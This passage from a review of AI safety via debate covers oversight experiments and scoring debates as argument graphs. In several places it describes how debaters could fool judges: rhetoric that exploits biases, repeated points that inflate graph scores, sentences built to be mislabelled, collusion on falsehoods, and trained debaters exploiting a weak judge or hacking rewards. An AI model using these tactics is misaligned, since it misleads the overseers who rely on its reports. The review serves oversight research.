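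For oversight, whether judges reach the right answer matters more than whether their verdicts match a formal rule. In Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, human debaters, most of them from a university debate team, argued over questions about short stories that the judge had not read. They could show the judge short verified quotations. The study compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. When GPT-4 did the arguing, there was no difference in accuracy between the two.

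Two studies from 2024 used language models as judges. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al.) found that debate helped weaker judges when they could not see the text the questions were about. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al.) also included problems in which the judge could see everything. On those problems, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

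When the judge cannot see the source text, debate looks useful partly because the debaters find the relevant passages. This does help the judge, but a judge facing a much more capable AI system may have all the evidence and still not understand it.

### Judges who cannot solve the problem

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, withheld only the correct answer from the judge. They used 976 programming problems and 120 abstract grid puzzles. One model proposed a solution, and a second copy of that model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct, and its verdict could serve as a reward in training. In the comparison condition, the first model defended its solution without a critic.

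The last column of the table shows the change in macro-F1. This score weights correct and incorrect solutions equally, so a judge who approves everything does badly.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
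| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |

Debate helped in three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. With simpler instructions for the judge, the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points. In the three successful pairings, judges approved incorrect solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. This matters for training because approving a wrong solution rewards the model for producing it.

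Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for success: the critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must check what the critic says. Both conditions failed in the two unsuccessful pairings. The gpt-oss judge, for example, did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic but in only 16–31% with one, when it tended to summarise the critic's view instead of testing it. Because they studied only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues treat these conditions as a hypothesis.

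The debaters' replies to each other made no measurable difference. In the successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict in 94–99% of cases whether or not it saw any rebuttals. Rebuttals matter most when an objection is false, and these critics seldom made false objections. Their usual mistake was to approve a wrong solution. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems against the two theories, which both depend on debaters answering each other's arguments. Critics trained to win might object to everything, which would make rebuttals more important.

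The puzzle results are relevant to cases where the debaters are much stronger than the judge, because the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved only an eighth of the puzzles alone and still benefited. It could check a specific complaint, such as that a proposed rule failed on one of the grids. A critic of a research plan may not be able to offer a complaint that is as easy to check.

### People and weaker models as judges

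Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied judges who lacked specialist knowledge and often started out wrong. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known developments in science and technology. For example, someone who believes that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed will probably answer a question about American policy on them incorrectly. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement in a pair, taking three turns of up to 100 words. The experiments with people had 507 participants across five conditions, and about half of those in each condition began with a false general belief.

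| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People judging alone | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Groups of people, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

All these changes are statistically significant except the fall for Claude Sonnet 4. For people who consulted a single adviser instead, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is not a significant change.

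The evidence that debate works better than consultancy for people is weaker than it looks. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. The groups finished about nine points apart, and with roughly a hundred people in each, a gap that size could easily be due to chance. Rahman and colleagues, in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), found smaller gains among people who started with higher accuracy.

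The contrast between people and AI models is also hard to interpret. Most of the AI judges already knew many of the answers, and Claude Sonnet 4 was still more accurate than people after its score fell. To get AI judges that started out wrong, Carro and colleagues instructed them to hold a false belief but to abandon it if they heard strong reasons. A model that kept the belief may have been following the first instruction. When Carro and colleagues assigned true beliefs to half the judges and false ones to the other half, debate raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1% and of GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%. Three other commercial models showed no significant change. These mixed results make the paper's title too sweeping about AI models.

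Elasky and colleagues may have found larger gains because their critic could agree with the proposed solution, which made its disagreement informative. In Carro and colleagues' debates, one side always had to defend a falsehood, so the judge could learn nothing from the mere fact that the debaters disagreed.

Voting helped human judges, but discussing the debate with other judges afterwards did not help them further. Discussion could make AI judges' verdicts worse. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outnumbered judges gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time but corrected a wrong one only 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, outnumbered judges gave up a right answer 18.7% of the time and corrected a wrong one 25.8% of the time. Copies of one model may share the same mistakes, so adding more of them is a poor safeguard.

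People's confidence was more useful. Judgments that people made with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, but only about 28% of judgments were that confident. A designer could train debaters on these judgments alone, but that would mean discarding most of the human work. These results come from short factual questions and debaters without special training in persuasion, so they give only modest support for using people to judge much stronger systems.

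### The effect of rhetoric

Making the same point more impressively does not change an argument graph, but it may sway a human judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had language models debate who was guilty in four detective stories. Each of 369 people judged one debate without having read the stories, relying on what the debaters chose to tell them. In 64 of the 68 debates, one side used a rhetorical style meant to exploit a known bias in human judgment. That side accused the real culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others.

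The rhetoric moved judges towards the side that used it by an average of 8.6 percentage points compared with the plain versions (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Liu and colleagues tried four styles. All four estimates were in the same direction, but none was statistically significant by itself.

They had kept only debates in which the rhetoric swayed at least one of six AI judges and swayed none in the opposite direction. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of rhetoric selected because it worked on AI judges. Training might select for similar rhetoric, since a model of human judgment may judge most of the training debates. But if both debaters learned the same tricks, the effects might partly cancel out.

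Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, but only 41% when it spoke second. That side spoke first in every version of two stories and second in every version of the other two, so the difference may be due to the first two stories being easier rather than to speaking order. Swapping the speakers within each story would show whether speaking order matters, and Kovařík and Carey's test for a bad debate requires the same swap.

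Judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Instructing judges to look for such evidence might help, though those who looked for it may have been better judges anyway. The results show that rhetoric can mislead judges of a debate, but Liu and colleagues did not test whether judges would do better with a single adviser or with no help. They also told the debaters which styles to use, so the experiment does not show how much more a far more persuasive system would mislead judges.

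### Cooperation instead of rivalry

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) question whether the advisers should be rivals. In their alternative, two models that disagree look for the crux, the point on which their disagreement depends. After each exchange, either model may keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model gives the final answer. Formal argumentation researchers would call this an inquiry rather than a persuasion dialogue.

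The questions came from three sets of very difficult exam questions. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, could see each question but lacked the skill to answer most of them. Jiang and colleagues kept 620 cases in which two stronger models gave different answers and exactly one was correct. The methods used for comparison were a standard debate and "double consultancy", in which the judge reads separate arguments from two models that do not respond to each other.

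| Advisers | Judge alone | Double consultancy | Debate | Disagreement resolution | More accurate adviser alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% | 64.4% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% | 64.9% |
| Average | 19.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% | 64.6% |

Debate did no better than picking one of the two answers at random, which would be right half the time. Cooperation beat debate by 12.9 points on average, but most of this gain came from the second pair of advisers. With the first pair, cooperation did worse than double consultancy. On average, cooperation also did slightly worse than always trusting the more accurate adviser, though a judge may not know which one that is.

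The cooperating advisers agreed in at least 96% of cases with each pair. When they agreed, GPT-4o-mini, the judge, accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. The accuracy of the method therefore hardly depended on the judge's own assessment, but on whether the advisers persuaded each other of the truth.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are honest, and argue that dishonest advisers would defeat debate too. The experiment is good evidence that honest advisers should cooperate when the judge is very weak. With somewhat stronger judges and the first pair of advisers, however, debate did about three points better than cooperation. The experiment does not test advisers who might collude on a falsehood, which is the problem Irving and colleagues meant rivalry to address.

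This result seems to conflict with the success of debate on code and puzzles, where the judges were also weaker than the debaters and could see the whole problem. The choice of questions may explain much of the difference. Jiang and colleagues left out every question on which the two models agreed, and a weak judge may be unable to check a claim about graduate-level chemistry. In Elasky and colleagues' successful pairings, the judge could often test the critic's complaint for itself. When debaters are much stronger than the judge, whether the judge can test a complaint may matter more than whether the debaters are rivals.

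### Debaters trained to win

The experiments described so far used people or existing models and did not train debaters on the judge's verdicts. Carro and colleagues describe three studies that did. Arnesen and colleagues, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), found that this training made judges more accurate. Kenton and colleagues, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), found that models trained through debate exploited flaws in the reward less than models given standard training on an AI judge's ratings. Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters with a weaker AI judge and improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

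## Whether a free-text debate can be scored as an argument graph

Since judges can be swayed by rhetoric or stop checking for themselves, a designer might want a formal rule to do part of their work. The rule needs an argument graph, and a debate is only text. Turning one into the other and scoring it takes four steps:

1. Split the text into separate arguments.
2. Decide which arguments attack or support which others.
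3. Give each argument a starting strength, if the rule uses strengths.
4. Compute the outcome.

A program can do the last step exactly. The first three steps require understanding the text, and recent systems use a language model for them.

### Argument schemes and critical questions

Well before language models, the philosopher Douglas Walton and others developed argument schemes, which are templates for common kinds of everyday argument. Each scheme comes with critical questions to ask about any argument of that kind. Modgil describes the scheme for recommending an action: in circumstances S, doing A will have effect E, which achieves goal G and so promotes value V. Its critical questions include whether S is true and whether A has an undesirable side effect.

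Bob's case for Bali fits this scheme. The traveller is free and will have a passport (S), so going to Bali (A) would mean a week in the sun (E), which would give the traveller a rest (G) and be good for their health (V). When Alice raises the passport objection, she is answering no to the question "Is S true?" The scheme helps with the first step because a reader knows which parts of an argument to look for, and the questions help with the second because they show where the argument can be attacked.

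Modgil reports that in the system that helps clinicians argue about transplant organs, the general schemes were often too broad to guide people in writing arguments. The system needed versions of the schemes for medical actions, and in particular for their safety. Debates about software or research plans would probably need their own versions too.

Language models can now apply the schemes. In *R-Debater*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model label speeches from past debates using seven of Walton's schemes, such as expert opinion and analogy, and grade each use from poor to excellent, based partly on how well the speech dealt with the critical questions. They used this collection to help a model write new speeches, and experienced debaters preferred its debates in over 75% of comparisons. This is evidence about the quality of the debating, but it does not show that the grades favour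 the side that is right.

### Finding the attacks in a text

In *From Argument Components to Graphs*, Baba and Chudziak (2026) tested the second step on student essays in which people had already marked the arguments. A language model classified each of 2,407 ordered pairs of arguments by whether the first supported the second, attacked it or did neither.

Their best method had an F1 score of 0.63 for supports but only 0.43 for attacks. For attacks, F1 combines the share of real attacks that the method finds with the share of its attack labels that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The essays contained 42 attacks, so a method that labelled 56 pairs as attacks and was right about 21 of them would score 0.43.

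In the best method, when the first model was unsure of a label, two others debated rival labels before a judge model. Using debate on the least certain 14% of pairs improved the overall score slightly, but using it on every pair scored lower than asking one strong model.

These figures are a rough guide at most. There were few attacks, the models date from 2025, and essay writers mostly support their own claims. In a debate, the speaker's identity already suggests which arguments conflict, but debaters, unlike essay writers, may have reason to disguise an attack or make an irrelevant remark look like one.

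Misra, Orvieto and colleagues (2026), in *GRASP*, had six language models score how strongly each argument in a debate attacked each of the others, rather than give yes-or-no labels. A formula then ranked the arguments by how well they withstood attack, counting an attack on an attacker as a defence. When the models ranked the arguments directly from the text, two models agreed on which of two arguments was stronger about two thirds of the time, compared with about four fifths when the formula ranked them from the models' scores.

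Some of this gain may come from making every model use the same formula. Agreement also doesn't show that the scores are accurate. Misra and colleagues state that their scores do not measure truth, and found that they had little to do with how convincing people found the arguments.

The agreement also does not carry over to the graphs that Dung's theory requires, in which an attack is either present or absent. When Misra and colleagues kept only the attacks that scored above 0.6 in one debate about breaking up technology monopolies, the six models produced visibly different graphs. The grounded extension of a debate could therefore depend on which model produced the graph.

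### Graded strengths

A graded semantics gives each argument a strength between 0 and 1, whereas the grounded extension either includes an argument or leaves it out. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) explains that a graded semantics usually works in two steps. One function combines the strengths of the argument's attackers and supporters, and another uses the result to adjust the argument's starting strength.

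The recent systems often use a graded semantics called DF-QuAD. It combines a group of arguments with strengths v₁, v₂, …, vₙ as follows:

F = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…(1 − vₙ)

If the group is empty, F is 0. Let v₀ be the argument's starting strength, vₐ the combined strength of its attackers and vₛ the combined strength of its supporters. Then:

- if vₐ ≥ vₛ, the final strength is v₀ − v₀ × (vₐ − vₛ);
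- if vₛ > vₐ, the final strength is v₀ + (1 − v₀) × (vₛ − vₐ).

Suppose a claim starts at 0.5 and has one attacker at 0.8 and one supporter at 0.4. The attacker is stronger by 0.4, so the claim ends at 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3.

In a larger graph, the program starts with the arguments that nothing attacks or supports and works towards the claim. Suppose Bali starts at 0.5, the passport objection at 0.8 and the reply about expedited service at 0.9. The reply reduces the objection to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.08, and Bali ends at 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.46. Bali recovers only in part, whereas it recovers completely in the grounded extension. Similarly, when people rated arguments about a car battery, the attacked argument recovered only in part.

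If the system accepts only claims above 0.5, that small shortfall is enough for it to reject Bali because of an objection that Bob has almost entirely refuted. Bob also needs a supporting argument. If he adds that Bali is warm, with a strength of 0.6, Bali's score rises to 0.76.

The score also depends on how someone splits the text into arguments. Ten objections with a strength of 0.2 each combine to 0.89, so they count for more than one objection with a strength of 0.8. A debater could exploit this by repeating a point in different words, unless whoever draws the graph recognises the repetition.

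Another graded semantics, called quadratic energy, adds the strengths instead of multiplying them. It gives the claim in the first example a strength of 0.43 rather than 0.3. Both formulas are reasonable, and the text of a debate does not determine which to use.

### Language models that build their own graphs

In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (2024), Freedman, Dejl and colleagues had language models carry out the first three steps. Given a claim, the model writes one argument for it and one against it. It then estimates how sound each argument is, and DF-QuAD computes the claim's final strength. The system calls the claim true if that strength is above 0.5. In a deeper version, the model also writes one argument for and one against each of the first two arguments.

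They tested this on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. One set came from questions that invite common misconceptions, another from questions that need several steps of reasoning, and the third from medical exams. They compared the method with asking the model directly and with having it reason step by step before answering. The table gives the accuracy of the simpler version for two of the models.

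| Claims | Model | Asked directly | Step-by-step reasoning | Graph, claim starts at 0.5 | Graph, model sets the claim's starting strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions | GPT-4o mini | 78% | 79% | 74% | 81% |
| Several steps | GPT-4o mini | 77% | 75% | 66% | 74% |
| Medical | GPT-4o mini | 74% | 72% | 62% | 71% |
| Medical | GPT-4o | 85% | 85% | 74% | 83% |

When the claim started at a neutral 0.5, so that only the arguments counted, accuracy was 4 to 12 points lower than when the model answered directly. The graph method matched direct answering only when the claim's starting strength was set to the model's own confidence in it. Much of the accuracy therefore came from the model's initial confidence. Freedman and colleagues are right that the graph shows exactly how the program reached its verdict, but in the more accurate version it doesn't explain the starting strength, which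 is one of the most important numbers in the calculation.

The graph's main advantage is that a person can change it. In one example, the system wrongly labelled a claim false. A user who spotted a fallacy in the attacking argument could lower that argument's strength from 0.9 to 0.5, which would change the verdict to true. Freedman and colleagues also proved that strengthening an argument for a claim cannot lower the claim's final strength, and strengthening an argument against it cannot raise it. This holds whether or not the user is right. They left tests with people for future work.

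Freedman and colleagues' method did worse on real debates. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) tested it on 2,186 yes-or-no questions about the outcomes of debates, such as whether a party won its US Supreme Court case or whether Wikipedia's editors decided to delete an article. The method was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 74.4% for the same language model without a graph.

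Han and colleagues then built a version for debates, in which the model writes arguments from each speaker's point of view. The model rates separately how sound each argument is and how strongly it bears on its target, and a second model supplies the starting strength of the answer. This version reached 78.4%, compared with 77.0% for the second model alone, so the graph added only 1.4 points.

The formula did better in other comparisons. It was more accurate than a language model that read the same arguments and gave its own verdict, which was right 73.9% of the time, or 75.1% when it also received the graph with all the strengths. But the calculation helped mainly when that model was unsure. When the model was at least 80% confident, the graph corrected 25 of its mistakes and introduced 33 new ones.

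Most of these questions are about who won or what people decided, so answering them well means predicting human verdicts. That could be the wrong goal for oversight, since human verdicts may be mistaken.

Han and colleagues also applied the grounded extension to sets of evidence from the web. If two passages contradicted each other, the more credible one attacked the other. One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole in a man's oesophagus. A news headline said that it had, but the article explained that he had torn his oesophagus by vomiting. The article's text had a higher credibility score than the headline and so defeated it. The model, which had previously got the question wrong, then answered correctly. Such cases were uncommon. With ten passages per question, the grounded extension contained every passage 73% to 94% of the time, depending on the set, and so gave the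 model no reason to prefer one passage to another.

### Several agents and one graph

Two other systems from 2026 have separate agents attack each other's arguments. *Rashomon Memory* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) describes a memory for an AI system with several goals. In the paper's example, a company gave a client a 15% discount. One agent remembers this as a way of building trust, another as a risky precedent and a third as lost profit. When someone asks a question, each agent proposes an answer and may attack the others' answers as misleading, and a program computes the grounded extension.

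When the three agents were asked about the company's current risk exposure, the risk agent attacked the other two and neither attacked it back, so only its answer survived. When they were asked how to prepare for a meeting with the client, all three attacked each other, so the grounded extension was empty and the system reported the disagreement instead of choosing an answer. That may be useful to a manager, but it doesn't help a judge who has to pick a winner.

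Sadowski and Chudziak tested their system with four questions on eight remembered events. They did not compare it with another method or run a user study, and they do not claim that it improves answers. They add that with three agents, a simpler rule would often give the same result.

*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) deals with questions that have no agreed answer, such as whether free will exists. Each agent keeps a graph of its definitions, assumptions, evidence and claims, and each of these has a strength. No claim may be stronger than the weakest thing it depends on. The strength of the agent's overall position is the average strength of its n claims multiplied by n/(n + 1). Three claims at 0.8 give 0.6, and a fourth at 0.8 raises this to 0.64, so an agent can strengthen its position by adding claims as well as by improving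 them.

The agents challenge each other's claims, and another language model, the adjudicator, decides each exchange by standards of logic, ethics or both. Giovannelli and Kent had an agent that relied on observation debate free will with one that believed in the supernatural, ten times under each setting. The first agent won eight of the debates judged on logic alone, and the second won nine of those judged on ethics alone.

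The reversal came from the adjudicator's verdicts on individual exchanges, not from the graph. Under the ethical standard, the two positions ended with the same average strength, 0.52, so the verdicts determined the winner. The adjudicator left 73% of the exchanges undecided. The experiment shows that the choice of adjudicator can matter more than the structure around it. Because the questions have no agreed answers, the experiment cannot show whether either standard leads to the truth.

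### Checking the graph

Elasky and colleagues distinguish debates before a judge, which are meant for oversight, from discussions between models meant to produce better answers. None of the argument-graph experiments described here tested oversight. Freedman and colleagues and Han and colleagues measured accuracy, Sadowski and Chudziak demonstrated a form of explanation, and Giovannelli and Kent studied how their settings affected the outcome. None of them trained debaters to win before a weaker judge and then measured whether a graph helped that judge.

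A single wrong label can greatly distort a claim's score. In the earlier example, the claim starts at 0.5, with an attacker at 0.8 and a supporter at 0.4. If the model mistakes the attacker for a second supporter, the claim's final strength is 0.94 instead of 0.3. The calculation is still correct, and nothing in the result shows that the label was wrong.

A person can look for such errors more easily in a graph than in a verdict that a model gives without one. A program can guide the search by changing one label or strength at a time and listing the changes that would reverse the verdict. In an example from Han and colleagues, a debate about performance-enhancing drugs in sport, the answer scored 0.53 with two particular attacks in the graph and 0.49 without them. Someone with little time would do well to check those two attacks first. A long debate may have many such labels, and in a technical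 debate the person may not be able to tell whether an attack is sound.

Designers usually have another language model do this checking. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, tested one on 112 short texts for which people had drawn the correct graphs. When they damaged the graphs on purpose, for example by adding a circular chain of support, the model detected at least 96% of each kind of defect. But it also flagged 11 of the 112 correct graphs as wrong, sometimes because it misclassified a statement that blocked an argument as one that supported it. Its verdicts on 6.2% of the correct graphs varied across three identical queries.

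They recommend using the most reliable check available for each property. A program can confirm that every argument in the graph appears in the text and that no chain of support runs in a circle. Another can compute whether the main claim survives and flag the graph if it does not. A language model should then review only what programs cannot decide. Uncertain cases should go to debate, and whatever remains should go to a person. The model or the person must decide whether one sentence counts against another, and the verdict depends most on this label.

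If training rewards debaters according to the argument graph, they have a reason to write sentences that the model drawing the graph will mislabel. Essays and past debates are a poor test of how well the model handles such sentences, because their writers were not trying to deceive a program. A model that draws graphs for debates between stronger systems may therefore need oversight itself.

Debaters could instead declare which statement each reply attacks, as speakers do in Prakken's dialogue systems and agents do in Giovannelli and Kent's. Nobody would have to work out the attacks from the text, and the opponent could dispute a false declaration. But when the debaters disagree about an attack, as Alice and Bob might over the closure of the expedited service, someone still has to decide who is right before a program can compute the outcome.
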